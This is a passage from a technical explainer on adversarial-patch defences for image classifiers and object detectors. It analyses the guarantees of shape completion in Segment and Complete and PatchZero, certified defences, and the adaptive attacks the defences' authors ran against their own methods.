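n_in − n_out ≥ (1 − γ)s².

A square qualifies if the number of marks inside it, minus the number outside it, is a large enough share of its area.

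### Computing the union quickly

A 500-by-500 image has 160,801 positions for a 100-by-100 square, and counting the marks in each square separately would take 1.6 billion pixel reads. Liu and colleagues instead build a table C in which C(i, j) is the number of marked pixels in the rectangle between the image's top-left corner and pixel (i, j). A running sum down each column, followed by a running sum along each row, fills the table. The count for the square whose upper-left corner is (i, j) then takes four look-ups:

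n_in = C(i+s−1, j+s−1) − C(i−1, j+s−1) − C(i+s−1, j−1) + C(i−1, j−1)

The final term restores a region that both subtractions remove. Subtracting n_in from the total number of marks gives n_out.

The algorithm now has a yes or a no for every possible upper-left corner. A pixel belongs to the union if at least one square containing it has a yes at its upper-left corner. The upper-left corners of the squares containing that pixel also form a square block, so a second table of cumulative sums counts the yeses among them with four more look-ups. The running time is proportional to the number of pixels in the image and doesn't depend on the patch size.

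### Unknown size and the search for a tolerance

A defender rarely knows s, so on COCO, Liu and colleagues allowed sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels and took the union of the masks for all five sizes. The guarantee still holds if the true size is on the list, and so does the argument that no smaller mask would be enough.

The tolerance is more troublesome. If γ is too low, no square qualifies and the patch stays in the image. If it is too high, squares qualify all around the marks and the mask swallows much of the picture. At γ = 1, the required surplus is zero, so every square would qualify even in an image without a single mark. Liu and colleagues therefore search upwards, using

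γ = 1 − 0.9 · 0.7^(t−1)

at step t. The tolerance starts at 0.10, rises to 0.37 and then 0.56, and reaches 0.994 at step 15. A square needs a surplus of 90% of its area at the first step, 63% at the second and 44% at the third. The search stops as soon as any square of any size qualifies. If none has qualified after 15 steps, the defence assumes that the image contains no patch.

Suppose that a 100-by-100 patch lies well inside an image and the segmenter marks only its top 70 rows. The distance is 3,000 pixels, or 0.30. At the first step, the true patch needs a surplus of 9,000 but has only 7,000, and no other square qualifies either. At the second step, the requirement falls to 6,300, so the true patch qualifies and the completed mask covers all of it.

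The mask also covers many pixels outside the patch, because every 100-by-100 square with at least 6,650 of the 7,000 marks now qualifies. Such a square can sit up to 33 rows above the true position, 3 rows below it or 5 columns to either side. Squares of 75 by 75 pixels just miss qualifying, with a distance of 0.378. The union spans at most 136 rows and 110 columns and contains 14,920 pixels, 49% more than the patch. Most of the excess comes from real ambiguity, since from the marks alone, the missing 30 rows could lie above or below them. With γ set to exactly 0.30, the union would still contain 13,000 pixels. The coarse steps of the search add the other 1,920.

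The overshoot depends on which pixels the segmenter misses. If the same 3,000 missed pixels were scattered evenly over the patch, the marked pixels would still show where all four edges were. The completed mask would then contain about 12,000 pixels, the same as when the segmenter makes no mistakes.

Two other papers report harm from enlarging masks. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) retrained the segmenter for face recognition and found that it located patches better, but the defence also hid eyes and noses more often, which made people harder to identify. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) reports that in the driving simulator CARLA, completion hid too much of the scene and made detection harder. Both papers base these observations on example pictures, which show that the problem occurs but not how often.

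### How the search can stop too soon

With a fixed γ, the guarantee covers every error up to γ. The search stops at the first step that produces any mask, even one that leaves out the true patch, so it doesn't extend the guarantee to errors up to 0.994. An error of at most 0.10 is safe because the true patch then qualifies at the first step. For larger errors, the outcome depends on whether another square qualifies before the true patch.

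For example, suppose the segmenter marks a perfect 100-by-100 square that is six columns to the right of the true patch, a distance of 0.12. The marked square and those up to five columns away from it qualify immediately, so the search stops with one column of the patch uncovered. That column is probably harmless, but the example shows that the guarantee for the whole procedure stops holding at a distance very close to 10%.

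A much worse failure also follows from the definitions, although Liu and colleagues do not report it as an attack. Suppose the attacker finds a 100-by-100 patch on which the segmenter marks only a 25-by-25 square in the interior. Since 25 is on the list of sizes, that square matches the marks exactly and qualifies at the first step. So do the four squares one pixel away from it. The search then stops with a mask of 725 pixels, and the other 9,275 pixels of the patch reach the detector. The true patch is at a distance of 0.94 from the marks and would have qualified only at step 9.

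The theorem is still true in this case because its condition is false, with an error of 0.94 against a tolerance of 0.10. But the defender sees only a small, tidy mask, exactly as if the attacker had used a 25-by-25 patch. Continuing the search isn't an easy remedy, because by step 9 the mask would contain about 32,000 pixels, more than three times the area of the patch. The defence would also mask far too many pixels whenever the patch really was small.

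To stop the search at the first step, an attacker needs precise control, because the segmenter's mask may differ from the 25-by-25 square by at most 62 pixels over the whole image. A messier decoy can also work, however. If all the marks lie inside the patch, the true patch's surplus is the number of marks, and a smaller square stops the search first if its own surplus is a clearly larger share of its area. An attacker who can suppress most of the marks but not all could therefore try to gather the rest into one corner, though hiding the patch completely would be better still.

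### How close the segmenter's mask is in practice

The theorem does not limit the segmenter's error under attack. Self-adversarial training makes large errors less common but does not rule them out, and Liu and colleagues do not report how the distances were distributed in their experiments.

Their tuning results on xView, under adaptive attack, give some indirect evidence about the segmenter's error. With 5 steps, the formula above gives a final tolerance of 0.78. Allowing 15 steps raised the mAP from 15.2 to 17.5 against 100-by-100 patches, from 14.8 to 18.0 against 75-by-75 patches and from 16.5 to 19.2 against 50-by-50 patches. The extra steps can change the mask only in images where no square has qualified by step 5, so in some of the attacked images the segmenter's mask was probably more than 0.78 away from every candidate square, including the true patch. The exact gains are uncertain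 with only 200 images, and part of the improvement may have come from a longer search being harder to attack, but an error of 10% still does not look like a safe assumption on xView.

The benefit of completion in the ablation experiments is therefore an empirical result, and the theorem may not have applied to many of those images. A union of squares can cover most of a patch even when coverage is not guaranteed.

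If the segmenter marks nothing, every square has a surplus of zero, so none qualifies at any tolerance below 1. Liu and colleagues say their segmenter "very rarely" missed a patch entirely. In the CARLA tests, however, a segmenter retrained on noisy patches removed those patches but failed to detect a mosaic-like camouflage pattern.

False marks can also black out part of a clean image. At step 15, a 25-by-25 square needs a surplus of only four marks, so one false cluster of two by two pixels would be enough to black out a 48-by-48 area. This seems to have been uncommon, because the full defence left the mAP on clean images unchanged on both COCO and xView.

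### Patches that don't fit the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the patch is a single square of a listed size. When that assumption fails, completion can go wrong even if the segmenter marks exactly the right pixels. The table applies the formulas to five perfect masks, using the COCO sizes and assuming that the patches are far from the image edges and from each other. Only the first case meets the theorem's assumptions.

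| What the segmenter marks, without error | Step at which the search stops | Pixels in the completed mask | Patch pixels left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 100×100 square | 1 | 12,040 | 0 |
| One 90×90 square | 2 | 16,680 | 0 |
| One 50×200 rectangle | 6 | 40,400 | 0 |
| One 25×400 strip | never | 0 | 10,000 |
| Two 100×100 squares | never | 0 | 20,000 |

For the rectangle, the mask is four times as large as the patch, because only 125-by-125 squares qualify, and they can do so in many positions. In the two-patch case, each patch contains 10,000 marks and has 10,000 marks outside it, so its surplus is zero. When the algorithm considers one patch, it counts the correct marks on the other as errors. False marks elsewhere in the image can prevent completion in the same way, even around a patch that the segmenter has found in full.

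When the shape is unknown, Liu and colleagues take the union of the completed mask and the segmenter's original mask. That would remove the patches in the last two rows, because the segmenter marked them perfectly, but it doesn't protect against patch pixels that the segmenter missed. The squares also still overshoot, and Liu and colleagues observed that the masked area can be larger than the patch when they used other shapes. Zheng and colleagues noted that defences that do worse against irregular patches often locate patches with rectangles or use training data with too little variety. Even a square sticker usually doesn't look square in a photograph, because the camera rarely faces it straight on.

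### What a certificate would assert

Even when the mask covers the patch, the detector sometimes fails on the masked image, and the theorem does not rule this out. Liu and colleagues show an example in which the detector classified a black block as a television. Such mistakes were more common on COCO because its classes include televisions, traffic lights and suitcases.

A certificate over all patches of a given size guarantees the final output instead. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies that the defence will give a particular image the right label wherever the attacker puts the patch and whatever pixels it contains. The defence uses no segmenter. It tries masks at a fixed set of positions, chosen so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. To certify a clean image, the defender checks that the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks.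 If the attacker then adds a patch, some first mask removes it, and the label stays right under every second mask. The defence accepts a dissenting label from a first mask only if the label stays the same under every second mask. A wrong label cannot pass this test, because if the first mask leaves part of the patch visible, one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the right label. The defender can therefore check everything the proof requires on the clean image, whereas the condition for shape completion depends on what the segmenter does after the attack.

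Such certificates cover only some images. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *MRCert* that PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certifies 63.5% of 224-by-224 ImageNet images against 16-by-16 patches and 53.4% against 32-by-32 patches. An image without a certificate may or may not be vulnerable. PatchCleanser's check also requires the true label, so it can measure robustness on a test set but cannot certify a new photograph. MRCert can issue certificates for images that may already contain a patch. In a test with 16-by-16 patches, it issued correct certificates for 35.1% of the images on which the patch had fooled the undefended classifier.

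For object detectors, the proven figures are much lower. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, considered hiding attacks with one square patch covering 1% of a COCO image. When the patch could lie over the object, they certified between 11.7% and 18.1% of objects, depending on the detector and on whether the class label also had to be right. For a certified object, the guarantee is only that a predicted box will overlap some part of it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, guarantee an alarm instead of a correct answer, for every harmful patched version of a certified image.

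## Attacks by the defences' own authors

An attacker who knows about the segmenter needs a gradient that runs from each patch pixel through the whole pipeline to the loss. The threshold on the segmenter's probabilities blocks this gradient, so the attacker has to approximate it. Liu and colleagues used an approximate gradient to attack their own defence, Segment and Complete, and Xu and colleagues did the same with PatchZero. How far their results can be trusted depends on how good those approximations are.

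### From a patch pixel to the loss

Let x′ be the attacked image, m̂ the segmenter's probabilities, M̂ the mask they give at a threshold of 0.5, c the fill colour and x̂ the image that reaches the protected model h. The pipeline computes

x̂ = x′ · (1 − M̂) + c · M̂

and then the loss L(h(x̂), y). Segment and Complete without its completion step is the case c = 0, and PatchZero sets c to the dataset's average pixel value. If p is the value of one patch pixel, the chain rule gives

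dL/dp = Σ_i ∂L/∂x̂_i · [ (1 − M̂_i) · ∂x′_i/∂p + (c − x′_i) · ∂M̂_i/∂p ]

The sum runs over the whole image because changing one patch pixel can change the segmenter's output at many other pixels. The first term in the bracket is the pixel's direct effect on the protected model, which is zero when the mask covers the pixel. The second term is the effect through the mask. It contains the derivative of the threshold, which is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it is undefined.

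The second term is therefore useless as it stands. If the segmenter marks the whole patch, the first term is also zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. If the segmenter misses some pixels, the attacker gets a gradient for those, but that gradient doesn't account for the chance that changing them will push them into the mask.

### One pixel, with two substitutes

The straight-through estimator replaces the threshold with the identity on the backward pass, which gives a derivative of 1. The other common substitute in BPDA is a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Centred on the threshold, it becomes σ(k(m̂ − 0.5)), where k sets the steepness, and its derivative is kσ(1 − σ).

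Take a patch pixel with value 0.90 that the segmenter scores at 0.80, and let the fill be black. Suppose that the segmenter's score rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness and the loss by 2 per unit of brightness in x̂. For simplicity, suppose also that the pixel affects no other part of the mask. The mask covers it, so the direct term is zero. The gradient is then

- true derivative: 2 · (−0.90) · 0 · 0.5 = 0
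- identity: 2 · (−0.90) · 1 · 0.5 = −0.90
- sigmoid with k = 10: 2 · (−0.90) · 0.45 · 0.5 = −0.41

Both substitutes give a negative number, so the attacker darkens the pixel. PGD uses only the sign of that number, so each step is 0.01 with either substitute. After 60 steps, the pixel's value is 0.30 and its score is 0.50. The score no longer exceeds the threshold, so the pixel reappears in the image.

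The gradient now includes the direct term again, and the choice of substitute matters. With the identity, the gradient is 2 · (1 − 0.30 · 0.5) = 1.70. The attacker brightens the pixel, the mask covers it again, and the attack stays around the threshold. A sigmoid with k = 10 produces the same behaviour. With k = 50, however, the slope at the threshold is 12.5, the gradient is −1.75, and the attacker keeps darkening the pixel until it is further from the mask.

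A steep sigmoid has the opposite problem for pixels that the segmenter marks with confidence:

| Segmenter's score | True derivative | Identity | Sigmoid, k = 10 | Sigmoid, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.00002 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.000000003 |

In a real patch, these numbers act as weights in the sum over pixels. The steep sigmoid concentrates the attack on pixels that are close to leaving the mask, which is sensible if such pixels exist. But if the segmenter scores the whole patch at 0.97, the gradient nearly disappears again.

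### The attack on Segment and Complete

Liu and colleagues used the identity. They kept the settings from their tests of the defence one component at a time: 200 PGD steps of 0.01, 1,000 images from each dataset, and results averaged over three rounds with new random locations. For comparison, they attacked two simple cleaning steps, JPEG compression at quality 50 and smoothing over 3-pixel windows, by treating each entire step as the identity. The table gives mAP for 100-by-100 patches. "Non-adaptive" means the attacker ignored the defence.

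| Defence | COCO, clean | COCO, non-adaptive | COCO, adaptive | xView, clean | xView, non-adaptive | xView, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 21.8 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

JPEG compression and smoothing lost nearly all their benefit, while Segment and Complete lost about one point. The failure of the two baselines confirms that 200 steps are enough when the gradient is good. It doesn't show that the gradient through Segment and Complete was good, because that attack needed different substitutes.

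A gap of one point is suspiciously small. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, treat near-equal results for adaptive and non-adaptive attacks as a red flag, since knowledge of the defence should help an attacker a good deal. They examined thirteen defences against changes to the whole image, almost all of which their own authors had already tested with adaptive attacks, and got past every one. One of them, Mixup Inference, blends the input with other images before classifying it. The Mixup Inference paper reported 63.4% accuracy under a non-adaptive attack and roughly 57% under an adaptive one. When Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the blending step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, about what the classifier had without the defence (42.5%).

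The attack on Segment and Complete still left the segmenter trained only on fixed patches with almost no benefit on COCO, so the identity is a good enough stand-in for the gradient at the segmenter's own threshold. The score came almost level with the non-adaptive result only when Liu and colleagues added shape completion. Completion may have added its 3.5 points by covering more of the patch or by making the gradient worse.

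### Two attacks that Liu and colleagues dropped

Shape completion uses one threshold to decide which squares qualify, a second to decide which pixels they cover, and a third to merge the masks for different patch sizes. It also searches for the tolerance γ. To compute gradients for the attack reported in the table, Liu and colleagues replaced each threshold with the identity function and held γ constant at the value where the search had stopped. They also tried two more elaborate versions on 200 xView images, with 48 combinations of search settings at each of three patch sizes, for 144 comparisons per version.

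The first version included the search in the gradient by writing it as a nested formula. The formula takes the mask at the lowest tolerance and, if its area is smaller than the smallest permitted square, adds the result of continuing at the next tolerance. The "if" is another threshold, and the attack replaced it with the identity too. This attack was weaker than the plain one in 134 of the 144 comparisons, and it never beat the plain attack by more than 0.9 points of mAP. Liu and colleagues give no reason, but errors probably accumulate over the nested steps, of which there are up to fifteen, each with its own crude derivative.

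The second version addressed a flaw in the identity. The algorithm counts the qualifying squares that contain a pixel and masks the pixel if the count is at least 1. Suppose the segmenter marks a 100-by-100 patch perfectly. At the first tolerance, 61 squares qualify, and all of them contain the patch's centre. The identity assigns each of the 61 a slope of 1, as though disqualifying any one of them would unmask the centre, but the centre stays masked until all 61 are disqualified. The identity also assigns a slope of 1 to each of the more than 9,900 other 100-by-100 squares that contain the centre.

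Taking the maximum over the squares instead of their sum would leave the mask unchanged and restrict the gradient to squares that qualify. But the fast algorithm for completion works with sums and cannot compute a maximum. Liu and colleagues therefore used a smooth stand-in for the maximum called log-sum-exp:

log( Σ e^(C·q) ) / C

Here q is 1 for a square that qualifies and 0 for one that doesn't, and C = 10 · log 100, or about 46. Over 10,000 squares, the formula gives 0.2 if none qualifies, 1.00 if one does and 1.09 if 61 do. When 61 qualify, the slope with respect to q is 1/61 for each of them and practically zero for the rest.

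This attack was weaker than the plain one in 139 of the 144 comparisons. At the settings Liu and colleagues chose, it left the mAP 1.1 to 2.7 points higher than the plain attack did. They suggest that the attack was optimizing a function slightly different from the real defence. They had used log-sum-exp on both the forward and backward passes, which Athalye and colleagues warn against. On the defences Athalye and colleagues tried, an attack with the substitute on both passes was many times less effective than BPDA, or did not work at all. Liu and colleagues don't report the obvious next attempt, which would keep the true count on the forward pass and use log-sum-exp only for the gradient.

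The plainest attack worked best, which is unsurprising given that Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. Every added component can introduce errors and makes it harder to see why an attack has failed. They also caution that BPDA suits only functions that are already "almost differentiable". Shape completion hardly fits that description, because it makes yes-or-no decisions about counts of other yes-or-no decisions. The plain attack may still be weak, even though it beat the other two. An attacker could also run all three on an image and keep the most harmful patch.

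Liu and colleagues observed that patches optimized against the segmenter alone contained noise throughout the square, while those optimized against the full defence had more structured noise. This suggests that the gradient through the completion step carries information and that the attack responded to it.

Another of their experiments is stronger evidence that their attack was weak. On xView they limited how far the attacker could move each pixel from its original value. The defence did worse as they tightened the limit, which they attribute to the patches becoming imperceptible. But an attacker with no limit can use those same faint patches. If PGD does more damage with fewer patches to choose from, it is failing to find the best ones when it can choose any. Athalye and colleagues list this among their signs of masked gradients, because allowing larger changes should make an attack more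 successful. The 22.1 on xView is therefore almost certainly too high.

### The attack on PatchZero

Xu and colleagues used a sigmoid to approximate the threshold in their pipeline. The pipeline has only one threshold and no search, so an attacker has less to approximate. They used rectangular patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet photographs, and square patches covering 9% on RESISC-45 overhead images. They attacked with PGD, using 100 steps of 0.01 and no limit on pixel values, and with AutoPGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size, limiting changes to 0.3 per pixel. They also attacked Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC with 120-by-120 patches.

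The table gives accuracy for the two classification sets and mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for Pascal VOC. "Perfect mask" means the mask covers exactly the patch.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Perfect mask | PatchZero, attack on protected model only | PatchZero, attack on whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD | 14.4 | 81.4 | 75.6 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet, AutoPGD | 9.4 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 70.0 |
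| RESISC-45, PGD | 3.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| RESISC-45, AutoPGD | 1.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| Pascal VOC, PGD | 10.9 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 60.0 |

Knowing the segmenter gained the attacker 20 points on ImageNet with PGD, but only 6 on RESISC-45. Xu and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's greater variety makes the segmenter's task harder. PatchZero still kept a large part of its benefit on every dataset, and the drop suggests that the attack worked as intended.

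The AutoPGD results show how much measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. AutoPGD was stronger than PGD against both undefended classifiers. Against the whole pipeline, it was still stronger on RESISC-45, but on ImageNet it left accuracy almost 15 points higher than PGD did. Its limit of 0.3 per pixel may have weakened it there. If Xu and colleagues had reported only AutoPGD, PatchZero's robust accuracy on ImageNet would have appeared to be 70%. An attacker could run both attacks and use whichever patch works, so accuracy would be at most 55.5%.

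They also tried a third method, a patch version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only against the classifier, and the entry for the whole pipeline is blank. That result would have been useful because the segmenter had the most trouble with these patches, which look less distinctive than the others.

The detection test also has a weakness, because the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3, in steps of 0.1, and so could reach the limit in three steps. This is a coarse search over a narrow range, and an attacker who prints a patch has no such limit. The comparison with JPEG compression, which scored 48.1, is fairer than it looks, because JPEG compression was tested only against the attack on the detector.

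For video, Xu and colleagues attacked a classifier of human actions on 202 clips from UCF101. The patch stayed in the same place throughout a clip, and the attacks on the whole pipeline ran for 20 steps of 0.2. PatchZero's accuracy was 94.6% on clean clips. With PGD, it fell to 81.7% for patches covering 5% of the frame and 82.7% for patches covering 10%. With AutoPGD, it fell to 73.3% and 76.2%. Larger patches were more harmful without a defence but slightly less harmful with PatchZero. This is only a weak sign that the attacks stalled, because the differences amount to two clips for PGD and six for AutoPGD, and larger patches may be easier to find. However, 20 steps is few for BPDA.

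### Is the identity weaker than the sigmoid?

Xu and colleagues believe the identity gradient in Segment and Complete is weaker than their sigmoid, but they had no code for Segment and Complete and did not test this. The results appear to fit the claim, since PatchZero lost up to 20 points to its authors' attack and Segment and Complete lost one point to its own authors' attack. But the two defences differ in their segmenters, training, datasets and protected models, and only one has a completion step.

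The substitutes may also be more similar than their names suggest. A segmenter with one output per pixel usually computes its probability by applying a sigmoid to a raw score, so a probability above 0.5 corresponds to a raw score above zero. Using the identity in place of the threshold on the probability therefore gives exactly the same gradient as using a sigmoid in place of the threshold on the raw score. The gradient depends on where the substitute is applied and how steep it is, and Xu and colleagues do not give the steepness of theirs.

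The formula for the attack in *RADAP* replaces the threshold on the probability with an ordinary sigmoid, with k = 1 and no shift. The slope of this sigmoid stays between 0.20 and 0.25 for probabilities between 0 and 1, so it is nearly a straight line. This attack still made RADAP's segmenter useless against respirator-shaped patches, just as an attack using the identity defeated the segmenter trained on fixed patches in Segment and Complete. Any weakness in the attack on the full Segment and Complete therefore more likely comes from the thresholds in its completion step.

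### When the defence repaints the hole

With inpainting, the fill is no longer a constant. If F(x′, M̂) is the repainted content, then x̂ = x′ · (1 − M̂) + F · M̂, and the chain rule gains a third term inside the bracket:

M̂_i · dF_i/dp

The simplest way for an attacker to handle this term is to run the inpainting and then hold F constant when computing gradients. This leaves the same formula as for a coloured fill, with F in place of c, but ignores any influence of the patch on the fill. The attacker can also treat the whole repair as the identity, though this approximation is as poor inside the hole as it was for Local Gradients Smoothing. If the inpainting is a neural network, the attacker can differentiate through it exactly, but this takes a lot of computation for diffusion models, which repaint in many steps.

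*ME-Net*, another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The paper's own attack treated both steps as the identity when computing gradients, and a rerun of it left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 35%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random sets of deleted pixels at each step, which lowered accuracy to 15%. They then found that the reconstruction was not close to the identity, but a more exact gradient through the deletion step didn't improve the attack. The identity had been a good enough substitute, and the original attack had failed mainly because it ignored the randomness.

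Whether inpainting helps the defender depends on what the repair network receives as input. If it receives only pixels outside the mask, a mask that covers the whole patch removes all of the attacker's influence, as a black fill does, but any strip of the patch that the mask misses can influence both the fill and the protected model.

Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, built a defence for traffic sign recognition in which the patch reaches the repair network even when the mask is perfect. One part of their network locates the patch from its edges and from unusually strong internal activations, and another repaints it. The repainting part does not start from an empty hole. It rescales the marked region so that its mean and standard deviation match those of a ring around it:

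(x_m − μ(x_m)) / σ(x_m) · σ(x_n) + μ(x_n)

with x_m for the marked region, slightly enlarged, and x_n for the ring. Suppose the values in the region have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and those in the ring 0.6 and 0.05. A patch pixel of 0.95 becomes 0.675 and one of 0.20 becomes 0.55. The contrast shrinks to a sixth, but the pattern survives, and later layers work from it. Chen and Wei train these layers to produce an image whose features in the classifier VGG19 match those of the clean original, which should suppress patterns of the kind seen in training. An adaptive attacker would look for a pattern that the layers pass on, and would have a usable gradient for finding it.

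They chose inpainting because a black fill destroys context that the protected model could use. *PAD* (2024), a defence that finds patches without training on them, argues instead for a black fill, on the grounds that if the location is accurate enough, the fill only has to eliminate the patch's influence. Under an adaptive attack, a black fill also prevents anything under the mask from leaking through.

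### What self-evaluation leaves open

A published attack sets an upper limit on a defence's robustness. In Xu and colleagues' tests, PatchZero classified 55.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly under attack. Its true robustness under the same conditions may be lower, because attacks they didn't run could fool it on more photographs.

Restarts are the easiest of these to add. PGD can get stuck, and a second run from a different starting patch may succeed. Xu and colleagues mention restarts when they introduce PGD but list no number of restarts in their settings, and Liu and colleagues report none. Each of the three rounds on COCO and xView used a new patch location, and the table gives their average, so they don't serve the same purpose as restarts. An attacker who can choose where to put the patch would keep whichever of the three locations was worst for the defence.

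The starting patch probably matters more than usual here. If the attacker starts from noise, the mask covers the patch at once and the gradient depends entirely on substitutes. If the attacker starts from the unaltered picture, the mask is normally empty and the gradient of the direct effect is exact until the segmenter begins to react. Faint patches succeed on xView, which suggests that some harmful patches are close to the unaltered picture.

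The choice of loss can also make an attack look weaker than it should. Liu and colleagues maximized the sum of Faster R-CNN's four training losses, which measure errors in candidate regions, final boxes and labels. A few very bad boxes can raise that sum steeply while hardly changing the mAP. They also tried two other published attack methods, both of which left the mAP above 40 on COCO, but they did not try a loss designed for this defence.

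Tramèr and colleagues give an example of how a better loss can strengthen an attack. One defence they attacked uses a separate network for each class to reject suspicious inputs. Its authors seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. But its authors' own attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes, although fooling the network for one wrong class was enough. Attacking one class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another.

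Neither Liu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report a test attack that treats evading the segmenter as a goal in itself. Such an attack could maximize

L(h(x′), y) − λ Σ_i max(0, m̂_i − 0.4)

where the detector runs on the image with the patch still in it, and the attacker pays a penalty for every pixel that the segmenter scores above 0.4. The formula contains no threshold on the mask, so the attacker needs no substitute for one. Once the penalty reaches zero, the mask is empty, shape completion has nothing to complete, and the detector's loss on x′ is its real loss. The difficulty lies in choosing λ, and Tramèr and colleagues advise against extra terms where a direct attack on the whole defence works. With Segment and Complete it is doubtful that the direct attack does work.

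Authors also have little reason to look for these attacks. They know their system better than anyone and have all the weights, but a successful attack may keep their paper from being published, while a failed one is a result they can report. This needn't involve bad faith. Liu and colleagues compared three attacks over dozens of settings and released their code, and Xu and colleagues published a 20-point loss. Still, Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to defeat thirteen defences from leading conferences in 2020. They had chosen the defences for variety, and none was a patch segmenter, so their results do not give a failure rate for patch segmenters. The results do show that an adaptive attack by a defence's own authors, which nearly every defence paper included by then, is not enough to establish robustness.

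Favourable figures are also repeated more often than unfavourable ones. PatchZero's lead of 11 to 13 points over PatchCleanser on ImageNet was measured under attacks on the classifier alone. When PGD targets the whole pipeline, PatchZero's accuracy is 55.5%, below the 64.3% that PatchCleanser scored under the simpler attack. Xu and colleagues had no adaptive attack for PatchCleanser. The 2025 survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues describes PatchZero as state of the art in classification, detection and video. Its entry on PatchZero mentions the training against adaptive attacks but not the accuracy under them.

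## Studies of patches designed to escape a known localizer

When Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues attacked their own defences, their only goal was to raise the protected model's loss at the end of the pipeline. Researchers who mainly study attacks often pursue two goals separately, trying both to harm the protected model and to make the finder miss the patch.

### The joint objective and its weight

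Let V(x′) measure how easy the patch is to find, on any scale where higher means more conspicuous. The attacker maximizes

L(h(x′), y) − λV(x′)

with the patch still in the image. With λ = 0, the attacker ignores the finder and gets the most harmful patch. With a very large λ, the attacker ends up with the picture's own pixels and does no harm.

Suppose an attacker can choose between three patches. Patch A has a harm of 10 and a visibility of 8, B has 7 and 3, and C has 2 and 0. If λ is the weight on visibility, A scores highest for λ below 0.6, B for λ between 0.6 and 1.67, and C above that. If the finder removes every patch with a visibility above 5, A is useless and B is the best choice. Making a patch less visible than it needs to be to escape the finder does not help the attacker, so the right λ depends on the finder. A careful attacker would optimize at several values of λ and test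 each resulting patch against the complete defence.

Even that search can miss a good patch. If B's harm were 4 instead of 7, B would still be the most harmful patch that the finder misses, but no weight would select it, because A scores higher than B for λ below 1.2 and C scores higher than B for λ above 0.67. An attacker can avoid this problem by maximizing harm under a fixed limit on V.

When an attack yields patches that hide better but harm less, the two goals may really conflict, or the optimizer may have failed to find patches that achieve both. A single patch that achieves both proves that the goals are compatible at that level. Showing that they conflict takes much more work, because one would have to plot the greatest harm found at each level of visibility, then add steps, restarts and other optimizers and see whether the curve moves. If it moves, the first curve reflected the optimizer's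 limits. With perfect optimization, raising λ, the weight on hiding, can never increase the harm, so an increase means that the attack missed better patches at the lower weight.

### Penalizing the finder's output

The most direct choice for V is the finder's own output, such as the sum of a segmenter's probabilities over the patch. Self-adversarial training in Segment and Complete uses only this half of the objective.

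In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) used both halves to test their own defence. The defence inserts an object into the image and checks how the detector responds, without using a segmenter. One kind of insert, the canary, is a picture of something like a zebra, optimized so that the detector recognizes it in clean images but misses it near an adversarial patch. If the detector misses the canary, the defence raises an alarm. The other kind, the woodpecker, is a pattern optimized to make the detector find a hidden person again, and the defence raises an alarm if a new person is detected. In their examples, a woodpecker could make the detector find the person again without touching the patch, while plain black, grey or noise blocks could not.

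The defence has to place the insert without knowing where the patch is. YOLOv8 reports an object only if its class score reaches 0.25, but the box around a hidden person often keeps a lower score, so the defence places the insert in or beside boxes that score above 0.05. Canaries caused false alarms in 4.9% of 6,071 clean images, and woodpeckers in 1.4%.

For the adaptive test, the attacker knew the whole defence, including the inserts. Against canaries, the attack minimized

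Σ_c [ L_hide(x′) + L_canary(x′ + c) ]

The first term is low when the detector misses the person, and the second is low when the detector still recognizes canary c. Against woodpeckers, the attack only had to keep the person hidden while the woodpecker was in place. Feng and colleagues ran these attacks on 488 images, with YOLOv8 as the detector.

| What the defence inserts | Possible inserts | Patches that got past | Hours of optimization |
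|---|---|---|---|
| A giraffe canary on the left | 1 | 338 | 381 |
| One of three canaries, left or right at random | 6 | 0 | 906 |
| A woodpecker on the left | 1 | 228 | 333 |
| A woodpecker, left or right at random | 2 | 0 | 434 |

A fixed canary fails against 69% of the patches, and randomizing it appears to solve the problem completely. A different attack method also failed in all 200 attempts against the two randomized versions.

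But the zeros are too low to be success rates for a single try. An attacker could reuse the 228 patches that beat the left-hand woodpecker. The randomized defence would use that woodpecker half the time, so about 114 of the 488 patches should get past it. Likewise, the 338 patches that beat the giraffe should get past the six-way defence about 56 times. Feng and colleagues may have counted only patches that beat every possible insert, as their discussion suggests. Otherwise, their joint attack did worse than reusing these patches, and the zeros reflect weak optimization. Their objective also weights both terms equally, and they report no tests with other weights.

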